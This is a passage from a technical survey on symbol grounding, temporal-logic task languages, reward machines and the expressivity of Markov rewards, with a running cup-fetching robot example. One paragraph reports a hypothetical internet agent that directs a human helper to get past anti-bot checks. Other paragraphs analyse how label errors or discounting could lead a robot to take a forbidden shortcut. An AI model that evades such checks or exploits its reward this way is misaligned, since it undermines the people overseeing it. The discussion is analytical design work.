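Harnad and Barsalou mainly explain how a system could recognise something as a cup, but the user asked for a particular cup. Roboticists use the term *anchoring* for creating and maintaining the link between the symbol for a particular object and the sensor data from that object.

Suppose the robot stores the symbol `cup-1` for the blue cup the user pointed out in the kitchen. It has to find sensor data that match the description, keep updating the cup's position while it is in view, and find the cup again after losing sight of it. If somebody washes up while the robot is in the hall, the robot may return to find two blue cups on the draining board. A perfect cup detector would not help, since both are cups. The robot needs other evidence, such as a chip in the rim or a memory of where the cup stood. If it chooses wrongly, it may deliver another person's cup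 and record *cup* as true.

### Meaning supplied by the designer

To learn, Harnad's network needs somebody to give it feedback about names. Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, consider this fatal to his proposal. They hold that a machine grounds its symbols only if it works out their meanings by itself, from scratch, by interacting with its environment and with other machines. Their *zero semantical commitment condition* therefore forbids building meanings into the machine in advance or loading them from outside later. The machine may still have sensors, actuators, algorithms and other resources that carry no meaning themselves.

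They apply the condition to PERC, an imaginary machine that has a video camera and follows Harnad's scheme, and ask how it could arrive at a category such as "quadruped animal". If its network learns under supervision, a person has chosen the training images and the correct answers. If the network looks for patterns without supervision, it still depends on built-in biases that somebody chose, and a person has to check whether the patterns make sense. They conclude that in both cases the meaning comes from outside the machine.

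Taddeo and Floridi argue that PERC would still need a general idea of a horse even if it let one particular horse stand for all the others. It would have to group the horses together before choosing one to represent them, and it would have to know that the chosen horse represents the group because of its four legs and not, say, because it is white.

They reviewed eight proposals and concluded that all failed. One was CLARION, a system by Ron Sun that learns by trial and error from rewards. Its programmer had decided what counted as success or failure, which in their view brought in meaning from outside. The same objection would apply to any reinforcement learning agent whose designer writes its reward function, including the cup robot.

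Another proposal, by Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen, used much less human help. Their robots recorded their distance from other objects over time, and the records fell into clusters that matched actions such as chasing, making contact and escaping. Taddeo and Floridi object that the programmer supplied the coordinates in which the robots plotted these records. This objection makes the condition very hard to meet. Plotting a number against time looks like a procedure the condition allows, and if it already counts as a meaning, it is unclear what a designer could build into a machine without violating the condition. Critics said that Taddeo and Floridi's own later solution failed the same condition.

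They conclude only that none of the eight proposals shows how a machine could ground its symbols *autonomously*. They accept that the proposals may work in practice, and that an engineer can build a machine whose symbols have some sort of grounding.

### Robots that invented colour words

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, claims that experiments in his laboratories had shown how symbols could get their meaning from sensing. He calls a symbol grounded if there is an effective method for deciding from sensor data whether its concept applies to an object. By that standard, the robot Shakey had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. It could carry out a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. But its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" meant in terms of sensor data. Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines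 of Meaning*, also conclude that Shakey's semantics came from people.

Steels also rejects supervised learning as a solution. A robot that learns words from examples finds its own method for applying them, but a person chose the examples and took the words and concepts from a human language. He therefore agrees with much of Taddeo and Floridi's requirement, although he thinks a machine can satisfy it.

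His main example is a colour guessing game for two robots. In some of the experiments, they were humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. They walk up to a table with coloured samples on it, and one of them, chosen at random, becomes the speaker. The game then runs as follows:

1. The speaker picks a sample and looks for a colour category that fits it and none of the others. A category is a region around a typical colour. If no category works, the speaker creates one.
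2. It says its word for the category. If it has no word, it invents one by stringing together random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima".
3. The hearer looks up the word, applies the category it associates with that word, and points to the sample that fits.
4. If the speaker agrees that this is the right sample, both robots strengthen the link between word and category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used, and a hearer that did not know the word uses the feedback to guess its meaning.

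The robots started without colour categories or words. Steels and his colleagues loaded different agents into the same robots, so they could run more agents than they had robots. In a population of 20 agents, the words and categories gradually converged until nearly every game succeeded. When agents only practised telling colours apart, without talking to one another, they also succeeded, but their categories varied much more.

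The experiment shows that agents can develop a shared vocabulary for colours without a person supplying the words or drawing the category boundaries. Whether it solves the grounding problem depends on how one counts what the researchers did supply: the rules of the game, a way to form categories around typical colours, the criterion for success and the colour samples. If they put out only shades of blue, the robots developed fine distinctions among blues. In discussion, Steels described the basic hardware as innate, including a memory that links words and meanings in both directions.

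Taddeo and Floridi had already criticised an earlier guessing game by Paul Vogt, a collaborator of Steels. They argued that such games show how robots come to share symbols that are already grounded. They remarked that adding more people who have only the Chinese dictionary does not help any of them learn Chinese. This objection is weaker against the colour game, in which robots create new categories when the existing ones fail to pick out a sample. Taddeo and Floridi's complaint about CLARION applies more directly, because the robots did not choose the goal of the game either.

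That goal matters to Steels's own account, since he says that a feature is meaningful if it is important, for instance for survival or for keeping a job. When he presented the work, the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller asked what the agents gained from aligning their words. Steels answered that they would otherwise fail to communicate. In the colour game, though, a failure leads only to lower scores for some links and perhaps a new word. Nunes and Antunes also include an agent's goals in their definition of grounding, but they let a designer supply them. By that definition, Steels's robots have a good claim to have grounded their colour words.

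### Six ways to represent the world

Some of this disagreement comes from people asking different questions. In *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*, Johnston and Williams (2009) therefore replace the question of intrinsic meaning with one that is easier to make precise: what problems can a system solve if its internal representations must meet a given standard? They keep Harnad's first seven conditions, which describe computation in general, and vary the eighth, which concerns interpretation. This gives six classes, each including all the systems in the rows above it.

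| Class | What must have an interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free | Every single symbol, with the same meaning everywhere | The control variables of an industrial robot |
| Semantically interpretable | Every unit that the system's rules handle, though its meaning may depend on context | Cyc, a project that encodes knowledge in symbols by hand |
| Iconic and symbolic | Each unit, or else a group of units that resembles what it stands for | Harnad's proposal |
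| Distributed | Each unit, or else a group of units, with no need for resemblance | A neural network that recognises symbols for a logical reasoner |
| Unconstrained | Nothing | A network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands |
| Non-formal | Nothing, and the physical environment can take part in the reasoning | Robots that use the world itself in place of a model |

Johnston and Williams define resemblance by comparing distances. For any two iconic representations $i_1$ and $i_2$ with meanings $m(i_1)$ and $m(i_2)$, they require

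$$|\,rdist(i_1, i_2) - sdist(m(i_1), m(i_2))\,| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $rdist$ measures how far apart the representations are, $sdist$ measures how far apart their meanings are, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted error. A small change in a picture of a face should therefore correspond to a small change in the face. Harnad's position then becomes the claim that no semantically interpretable system can be intelligent by his standard, but some iconic and symbolic system can.

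A robot that uses a trained network to evaluate *wet* and then checks a formula belongs to the distributed class. If a single network turned the robot's camera images directly into wheel movements, the robot would be unconstrained, and the network might contain nothing corresponding to *wet* for the formula to use.

Johnston and Williams prove that each class contains the ones before it. They believe, but do not prove, that each larger class can also solve problems that the smaller ones cannot. They leave open which things in the world can serve as meanings. If anything is allowed, they point out, one can "solve" the grounding problem by letting each symbol mean whatever situations cause the system to produce it. The robot's *wet* would then never be wrong, like the moisture bit in a situated automaton. They consider such meanings absurd.

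### Language models and the missing senses

A language model trained only on text is in much the same position as the person with the Chinese dictionary, although it has far more text to work from. It represents pieces of text as *vectors*, or lists of numbers, which it learns from how the pieces occur together. A new form of Harnad's problem is whether these vectors can refer to anything outside the text.

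Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, describe a disagreement over whether any system can derive real-world meaning from text alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that none can, and Ma and Narayanan regard this as the most commonly accepted view. They report that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that text-only models can derive meanings that extend beyond language, so that one could in theory map a model's internal states consistently and causally onto the world. Supporters of this second view can cite Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024), who found that language models form internal representations of space and time.

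If a model's vectors for cities reproduce the layout of a real map, this shows that the model has learned something about geography, but not that its symbols are grounded. Harnad's eighth condition requires that someone can interpret a system's symbols systematically, and he thought that symbols could meet it without any grounding. For grounding, the match must therefore also have the right kind of cause. The cities did affect the model indirectly, because people who visited or measured them wrote the text it learned from. The two camps disagree about whether this indirect connection is enough.

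Harnad's later work with Angelo Cangelosi and others suggests where second-hand learning might help. As Taddeo and Floridi describe it, a small neural network first learned to sort circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles on a simulated retina, and then to name them. It then learned new words from statements that combined them with old ones, such as "square is symmetric". The researchers called the slow learning from the senses "toil" and the learning from words "theft". On this account, words can pass on grounding only to a learner that has already grounded some of them, and a text-only model has never learned from the senses. Taddeo and Floridi again object that a teacher supplied the categories for the toil.

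Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding, but that an agent can have grounding without a body. By grounding they mean a mechanism that gives symbols consistent, causal values based on things outside the symbols, and by a body they mean a presence in physical space. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. In their view, language models show that prediction does not need grounding, but the other three do, because an agent that only manipulates symbols cannot rank one state above another or find out what its actions change. A digital environment with consistent rules could provide this feedback to an agent without a body. They take no side on whether text alone can ground meaning.

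Ma and Narayanan's example is a language model that works on the internet, writes its own tools and must earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It could fix code for money, compare the returns from different kinds of work and do more of what pays best. A human helper transfers money and gets past checks designed to keep out bots, but acts only on the model's instructions. They acknowledge that their argument depends heavily on its definitions. Someone who thinks intelligence includes physical skill, for example, would reject their list of four abilities. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build.

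If they are right, a designer still needs sensors for any task that concerns the physical world. The internet agent can read its bank balance directly, but it can't learn from text on the internet whether there is water on the bathroom floor this morning. But the sensor need not be part of a body, since a camera fixed to the ceiling could evaluate *wet* for a program that never moves.

### Reliable reference and intrinsic meaning

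The user of the cup robot needs *wet* to have reliable reference, meaning that it is true when the floor is wet and false when it is dry. To have intrinsic meaning, *wet* would have to mean something to the robot itself, whether or not anyone else interprets it.

Van Hateren argues that a causal connection between a sensor and a symbol is not enough to make the symbol *about* anything. In living things, he thinks, aboutness comes from an internal estimate of their own fitness, meaning their expected rate of reproduction. When the estimate is low, an organism varies its behaviour more, which may lead it to something better. Organisms whose estimates had little to do with their real fitness would have died out, so the estimate is about that fitness, and its parts are about the things that affect it, such as food or danger. Because it is an estimate, parts of it can be wrong or refer to things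 that don't exist. The theory therefore allows for false beliefs, which the situated automata of 1986 could not have.

Van Hateren reports that simulated organisms did better with such an estimate. The simulations support his claim that the mechanism helps organisms adapt, but they cannot settle the philosophical question of whether it also produces meaning. Copying it into a machine would require potentially unlimited self-reproduction, which he thinks people would probably not accept. Reproduction also seems a poor basis for the meaning of a household robot's symbols when its task is to fetch a cup. Van Hateren leaves open whether any other goal could serve the same purpose.

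Autonomy can also work against the user. A robot that developed its own floor categories, as Steels's robots developed colour categories, might group damp mats with dark carpets because both slow its wheels. It would come closer to Taddeo and Floridi's condition than a robot that had learned from labelled photographs, because they count labels as outside help. But it would be worse at obeying "never enter a wet area", because the labels connect a robot's *wet* to the user's.

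Labels cover only the floors that someone photographed, but a designer can use a moisture meter to check the robot on other floors. There is no agreed test for intrinsic meaning. Harnad would accept a system that could discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, whereas Taddeo and Floridi would still ask whether someone had taught it.

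## Task languages built on temporal logic, from 2005

An engineer who has a reliable detector for *wet* still has to state a condition on the robot's whole run. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, is a common language for such conditions. Engineers first used it to check what programs did, and by 2005 roboticists were also using it to produce a robot's movements.

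### Truth over a run of labels

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of labels $\sigma_0, \sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, where $\sigma_i$ is the set of atomic propositions that hold at step $i$. An atomic proposition $p$ is true at step $i$ if $\sigma_i$ contains it, and "not" ($\neg$) and "and" ($\wedge$) work as in ordinary logic. Four operators deal with time:

| Operator | Written | True at step $i$ if |
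|---|---|---|
| Next | $\bigcirc\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at step $i+1$ |
| Until | $\varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \psi$ | $\psi$ is true at some step $j \ge i$, and $\varphi$ is true at every step from $i$ to $j-1$ |
| Eventually | $\Diamond\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at some step $j \ge i$ |
| Always | $\Box\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at every step $j \ge i$ |

Only "next" and "until" are basic, since $\Diamond\varphi$ is short for $\text{true}\ \mathsf{U}\ \varphi$, and $\Box\varphi$ for $\neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$. Operators can be nested. If *charger* means that the robot is on its charger, $\Box\Diamond\,\mathit{charger}$ requires it to keep returning there, while $\Diamond\Box\,\mathit{charger}$ requires it to eventually stay there forever.

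A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The cup task becomes

$$\Diamond\,\mathit{cup} \;\wedge\; \Box\,\neg\mathit{wet}.$$

In one run, the first two labels contain neither *cup* nor *wet*, and the third contains only *cup*. The robot then stands still, so the third label repeats forever. Since *cup* is in $\sigma_2$, $\Diamond\,\mathit{cup}$ is true at step 0. No label contains *wet*, so $\Box\,\neg\mathit{wet}$ is also true, and the run satisfies the formula.

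In another run, the labels are "neither, *cup*, both, *cup*", with the last again repeating. The robot delivers the cup at step 1 and drives through a puddle on its way home. $\Diamond\,\mathit{cup}$ is still true, but $\sigma_2$ contains *wet*, so $\Box\,\neg\mathit{wet}$ is false and the run fails. The run does satisfy $\neg\mathit{wet}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{cup}$, because *cup* is true at step 1 and *wet* is false at step 0, the only earlier step.

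### An automaton for the cup task

A robot cannot wait for an infinite run to end before choosing its next move, so it needs a running record of how far it has got. An *automaton* keeps one. It has a finite number of states, reads one label per step and changes state according to fixed rules. For every LTL formula there is a *Büchi automaton* that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula, where accepting a run means visiting certain marked states infinitely often. For the cup task, three states are enough:

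- *Fetching* is where the automaton starts. It stays there while the label is "neither", moves to *delivered* if the label is *cup* alone, and moves to *failed* if the label contains *wet*.
- *Delivered* is the only accepting state. The automaton stays there as long as *wet* is false, and moves to *failed* if *wet* becomes true.
- *Failed* has no way out.

The run that stays dry reaches *delivered* at its third label and stays there, so the automaton accepts it. The run with the puddle reaches *delivered* at its second label but moves to *failed* at its third and stays there. To get the automaton for $\neg\mathit{wet}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{cup}$, the engineer would remove the transition from *delivered* to *failed* and make the label "both" lead from *fetching* to *delivered*.

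The next step is to pair the environment's state $s$ with the automaton's state $q$. The pairs $(s, q)$ form the *product*, which has 3,000 states if the flat has 1,000. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, the automaton reads a label and moves from $q$ to $q'$. The robot can then choose its action from the current pair without remembering anything else. The automaton's state replaces the memory bit that an engineer would otherwise add by hand, and the same construction provides the memory required for other formulas.

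### Planning on a known map

If the engineer has a map of the flat, a planner can search the product for a path that reaches an accepting state and can keep returning to one. Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots*, did this search with model-checking tools, which test whether a system can satisfy or violate a formula. The result is a discrete plan, such as "hall, kitchen, hall, study", but a robot's wheels need a continuous path. Fainekos and colleagues turned plans into trajectories with hybrid control, which switches between continuous controllers, and guaranteed that if a plan satisfied the formula, the motion did too. Without such a guarantee, a robot moving from one dry region to another could cut a corner and drive through a puddle.

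In the companion paper *Hybrid Controllers for Path Planning*, Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas (2005) used the Büchi automaton itself to supervise a family of feedback controllers. Heavier robots can't change speed instantly, so in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, Fainekos, Girard and colleagues designed a control law that makes such a robot follow a simpler model with a bounded error. A planner that knows the bound can keep the robot's planned path at least that far away from anything forbidden.

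A plan made in advance is of little use if something unexpected happens, such as a dishwasher leak. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) generated controllers that respond to sensor readings. Their guarantee depends on the engineer's model of the robot, a class of admissible environments and a task written in a fragment of LTL. It does not cover a leak unless the engineer included leaks in the admissible environments.

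### Rewards from a machine the learner can read

Without a map or a model, the robot has to learn by trial and error. Normally it can query its reward function but can't see how the function works. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) saw little reason to hide the function from the robot, since somebody has to program it anyway.

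Their *reward machine* is an automaton that outputs rewards as it changes state. It has a finite set of states $U$, a starting state $u_0$ and two functions. The function $\delta_u$ maps the current state and a label to the next state, and $\delta_r$ maps the old and new states to a reward function for that step. In a *simple* reward machine, each reward function is a fixed number. The machine can give a larger reward for one success than for another, whereas a formula is only true or false of a run.

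Toro Icarte and colleagues use a running example similar to the cup task. An agent in an office has to fetch coffee and bring it to a desk without stepping on any decorations. The machine has four states: no coffee yet, coffee in hand, decoration broken and coffee delivered. It gives a reward of 1 for moving from "coffee in hand" to "coffee delivered", and 0 otherwise. Once the coffee has been delivered, the agent can step on the decorations without losing reward, so this machine behaves like "until" rather than "never".

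A similar machine for the cup task gives a reward of 1 for moving from *fetching* to *delivered*. A robot that takes the shortcut through the puddle gets no reward, because the machine is already in *failed* when the robot reaches the desk. The designer therefore doesn't need to tune a penalty.

The learner gains from seeing the machine because it can then reuse its experience. In *Q-learning*, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate $\tilde q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, QRM, keeps a separate table of estimates for each state of the machine. After every step from $s$ to $s'$, it goes through *all* states $u$ of the machine, works out which state $u'$ and reward $r$ would have followed, and moves the estimate $\tilde q_u(s,a)$ towards

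$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q_{u'}(s', a').$$

If the cup robot drives through a puddle and then delivers the cup, it earns nothing for the delivery, because its machine is in *failed*. But QRM also computes the reward the same delivery would have earned had the machine been in *fetching*, which is 1. The robot can therefore learn from a failed run how to finish a successful one, which it couldn't do if it could only query the reward.

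In one experiment, Toro Icarte and colleagues had the agent learn four tasks in the office, including patrolling four marked places in order and delivering both coffee and mail. They ran 30 independent trials of up to 50,000 steps and tested the agent every 100 steps. QRM learned to solve every task optimally quite quickly. Ordinary Q-learning had not found optimal behaviour by the end. Two hierarchical methods, which learn a separate skill for reaching each event as soon as possible, settled on worse solutions. Such a skill takes the agent to the nearest coffee machine even if a slightly more distant one lies on the way to the desk.

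Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that QRM eventually finds an optimal policy if it stores its estimates in tables. The proof does not cover neural networks, which larger problems require, but a neural version outperformed the methods it was compared with in a simulated box of bouncing balls. Toro Icarte and Klassen later added automatic reward shaping in *Reward Machines* (2020), which gives the learner extra rewards before it completes the task.

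### Formulas that an agent has not seen in training

QRM learns a fixed set of tasks, and adding a new one requires retraining the robot. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a single agent to follow instructions given as formulas, including formulas it had not seen in training.

Their agent does without an automaton. After each step, it rewrites the formula so that only the unfinished part remains, a procedure called *progression*. The rule for "until" is

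$$\text{prog}(\sigma,\ \varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \psi) = \text{prog}(\sigma, \psi) \vee \big(\text{prog}(\sigma, \varphi) \wedge \varphi\ \mathsf{U}\ \psi\big),$$

where $\vee$ means "or" and $\sigma$ is the current label. For $\neg\mathit{wet}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{cup}$, the label "neither" makes $\text{prog}(\sigma, \mathit{cup})$ false and $\text{prog}(\sigma, \neg\mathit{wet})$ true, which leaves the formula as it was. The label *cup* turns it into "true", and *wet* alone turns it into "false". The agent receives a reward of 1 for "true" and −1 for "false", and the episode ends. A neural network encodes what is left of the formula and passes it to the policy together with the robot's observations.

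The reward is less suited to $\Diamond\,\mathit{cup} \wedge \Box\,\neg\mathit{wet}$. Delivering the cup reduces this to $\Box\,\neg\mathit{wet}$, which can become "false" but never "true", since the robot might always get wet on a later step. The robot therefore never earns the reward of 1. Its best possible total is 0, which it can get by staying on its charger. Vaezipoor and colleagues acknowledge that the reward gives no useful signal for formulas that no finite run can settle, and suggest giving a suitable reward after a very large number of steps, such as a million. A designer could also switch to "until" and accept that the formula would not cover the trip home.

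Because the policy receives the whole remaining formula, it can plan beyond the next subgoal. Vaezipoor and colleagues demonstrate this with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Each room has a blue square, but one also has a red square and the other a green one. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". An agent that plans only as far as blue picks the wrong room half the time, whereas theirs consistently solved both tasks. They drew other tasks from sets of up to about $10^{39}$ formulas. Of the three encoders they compared, a graph neural network, which can use the tree structure of a formula, generalised best.

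Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, went back to the automaton, partly to handle tasks with no end. Their method lists the paths from the automaton's current state to a loop that contains an accepting state, and turns each path into a *reach-avoid sequence*. This is a series of pairs $(A_i^+, A_i^-)$ in which $A_i^+$ contains the labels that take the automaton to the next state on the path, and $A_i^-$ the labels that take it somewhere else. The cup task has one sequence, in which the robot has to reach "*cup* alone" while avoiding every label with *wet*, and then keep avoiding those labels forever, including on the trip home.

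The agent trains on random sequences, starting with short ones. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for running into a label it should avoid. Given a new formula, the program builds the automaton and uses the agent's estimates to score each possible sequence from the agent's current position. The agent then follows the best-scoring sequence. For example, if the task is to reach a green or yellow zone without touching blue, and blue lies near green, the agent can head for yellow.

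Tracking some formulas requires a guess about the future. For example, $\Diamond\Box\,\mathit{charger}$ requires the robot to eventually stay on its charger forever, but no label shows that it has parked there for the last time. Jackermeier and Abate use automata that can jump, without reading a label, into a state where a single step off the charger means failure. The agent chooses when to jump, as if jumping were another action.

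The DeepLTL paper compared its method with LTL2Action and with GCRL-LTL, which learns to reach single propositions and combines these skills by searching the automaton. Each method trained for 15 million steps. The table gives the range of success rates over 16 complicated formulas.

| Environment | Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, a grid with letters | 5 | 0.41–0.79 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
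| ZoneEnv, a robot among coloured zones | 6 | 0.14–0.93 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.90–0.98 |
| FlatWorld, where zones can overlap | 5 | 0.07–1.00 | 0.00–0.82 | 0.86–1.00 |

DeepLTL had the highest rate, or tied for it, on every formula, and it was usually faster. On one LetterWorld formula that both DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL always satisfied, DeepLTL took 9.5 steps on average and GCRL-LTL took 25.6.

That speed may make the agent less safe, because Jackermeier and Abate discount every step and accept that the agent may then satisfy the formula slightly less often. The cup robot could satisfy it much less often. Suppose a four-step route runs so close to a puddle that the robot stays dry only 60 per cent of the time. The automaton gives no reward for a wet delivery, so with a reward of 1 for a correct one and $\gamma = 0.9$, this route is worth $0.6 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.39$. The safe twelve-step route is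 worth only $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$, so the robot takes a 40 per cent risk of doing what the user forbade. Jackermeier and Abate note that their method also works with *eventual discounting*, which discounts visits to accepting states but not the steps in between. The robot would then prefer the safe route.

### Encoders and predictors in 2026

Zhang and colleagues also use progression in their system LOTUS, and they focus on the network that encodes the formula. In LTL2Action, the encoder learns only through the errors of the policy that uses it. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the encoder as a policy whose action is the code it produces, and train it directly on the reward. Training also pushes the codes of two formulas closer together if the formulas yield similar rewards and progress to similar formulas. LOTUS covers only tasks that a robot can complete in a finite time.

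The gains in navigation are uncertain. On ZoneEnv tasks that combined more conditions than those in training, LOTUS had an average return of 0.74, against 0.55 for LTL2Action and 0.54 for DeepLTL, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across both navigation environments, only 3 of 11 comparisons with LTL2Action were significant. DeepLTL did no better than an agent with no formula on LetterWorld's avoidance tasks, although Jackermeier and Abate had reported success rates of at least 0.97 for it in LetterWorld. The two studies used different formulas and training, so part of LOTUS's lead may come from how Zhang and colleagues trained the methods they compared it with.

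The evidence is stronger for a simulated robot hand. LOTUS succeeded in 79 per cent of its attempts to operate taps it had not seen in training, compared with 60 per cent for LTL2Action and 55 per cent for DeepLTL, and both differences were significant. But an agent without any formula succeeded in 58 per cent, so the two older methods hardly helped with this task.

Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, drop both the automaton and progression. They note that translating a formula into an automaton can, in the worst case, take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of atomic propositions. Instead, a *predictor* network reads the whole run so far and estimates the chance that the agent will satisfy the specification. The predictor passes its internal features to the *actor*, which chooses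 the action.

Progress through the automaton affects the chance of success. A cup robot in *failed* has no chance, while one in *fetching* may have a good one, so a network that predicts success well has to distinguish the two states. Brozovich and colleagues prove that the features identify the automaton's state if the predictor is accurate enough and different automaton states always give clearly different chances. The second condition is doubtful early in training, because a robot that has not yet learned to carry a cup has almost no chance in *fetching* either.

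They tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep visiting a blue and a purple landmark, go to a yellow one after any visit to an orange one, and avoid a red landmark and a second robot. The method earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that had access to the automaton, though it learned more slowly. A simple classifier could recover the automaton's state from the predictor's features more than 99 per cent of the time.

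The method also worked on a task that no finite automaton can represent, in which the agent had to do one errand any number of times and then another errand the same number of times. In four of five training runs, it learned to do each errand nine times, and in the fifth it stopped at one. A competing method with a 137-state automaton that could count to 15 reached only two. However, an engineer checking a robot's progress can read *delivered* directly from an automaton. To interpret the predictor's features, she must first train a classifier, which requires the automaton.

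### Labels taken as given

All of these learning methods assume that a correct labelling function is available. Even Brozovich and colleagues' predictor learns from runs that a program has marked as successes or failures, and that program needs the true value of every proposition.

Outside a simulator, a single labelling error can leave the automaton in the wrong state permanently. Suppose the cup robot's detector wrongly reports *wet* on 1 per cent of dry steps, independently each time. On the twelve-step dry route, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 0.11$, and one false alarm puts the automaton in *failed* permanently. The robot therefore gets no reward for about one in nine perfect deliveries. If the detector instead misses a puddle, the automaton stays in *fetching*, and the robot collects its full reward at the desk and learns to take the shortcut again.

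## What formal task languages can and cannot express, 2018 to 2026

Even if the detector never makes a mistake, the designer's task language may be unable to express what she wants. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. This *reward hypothesis* would make rewards a language that can express any task. Whether it is true depends partly on what counts as a task.

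### Three things a task could be

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward function for a learning agent, Bob. They consider three things that Alice could have in mind:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- an ordering of policies, for example with some great, some good and some to avoid
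- an ordering of *trajectories*, which are runs of a fixed length. "Reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the subgoal within twenty" is a task of this type.

They ask which of these Alice can convey with a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the latest step. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all earn the same expected discounted total from the starting state and every other policy earns less. It expresses an ordering if the totals follow that order.

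Alice could also have a single best policy in mind. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that the question is then trivial, because every deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward. They prefer orderings of policies because a learner in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies the learner might end up with.

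### Keeping to the same side

Suppose a robot switches between the kitchen and the hall at every step, whatever it does. In each room it can keep left or right. The people in the flat want it to keep to the same side in both rooms, so that they know where to walk, but they don't mind which side. The acceptable policies are therefore left–left and right–right, with the kitchen listed first.

Let $k_L$ and $k_R$ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the kitchen, and $h_L$ and $h_R$ those for the hall. A robot that starts in the kitchen and follows policy $(x, y)$ earns $k_x$ at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and $h_y$ at the steps in between. Its discounted total is

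$$V(x,y) = \frac{k_x + \gamma h_y}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Left–left must have a higher return than left–right, so $k_L + \gamma h_L > k_L + \gamma h_R$, which means $h_L > h_R$. But right–right must also have a higher return than right–left, so $k_R + \gamma h_R > k_R + \gamma h_L$, which means $h_R > h_L$. No numbers satisfy both conditions, so no Markov reward expresses the task.

Abel and colleagues use the opposite example, in which the agent must take a different action in each of two states. They show that no choice of discount factor or transition probabilities makes that task expressible. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid cannot be expressed for the same reason.

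Rewarding left in both rooms would teach the robot an acceptable policy, but it would rank right–right last, below the two policies that annoy everyone. A reward machine can solve this with one bit of memory. It stores the side the robot took in the kitchen and gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot takes the same side in the hall. Left–left and right–right then get the same total reward, and the other two policies get none.

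Whether a task is expressible also depends on the definition of "express". Suppose every policy is acceptable except right–right. A reward of 1 for each step on the left ranks the three acceptable policies above right–right but does not give all three the same total. Equal totals would require $h_L = h_R$ and $k_L = k_R$, and right–right would then tie with them. The task is expressible if acceptable policies only have to score higher than unacceptable ones, but not if they also have to score equally. The task of keeping to the same side is not expressible under either definition.

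Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the proportion was higher when the policies in a set were less alike. But few designers want a random set of policies, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

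They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy earns each one. Every requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality, and standard software can solve a system of these. However, the designer needs the environment's transition probabilities to calculate the weights. She may also need a new reward function for each flat, because some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments, but no single reward function works in all of them.

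### Which preferences a reward can represent

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, look for the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference between *histories* (finite sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if the histories it produces are at least as good at every length from some point onwards.

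Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the user prefers one or is indifferent. This excludes a user who can't compare a broken vase with a ruined rug.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: her preference between A and B stays the same if both come with an equal chance of getting C instead.
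- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in her preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four are enough to give every history a utility, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility that it brings. But this reward may depend on everything that happened before. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1. They prove that a preference meets all five conditions exactly when it has a utility of the form

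$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ in front, and $r$ is a Markov reward.

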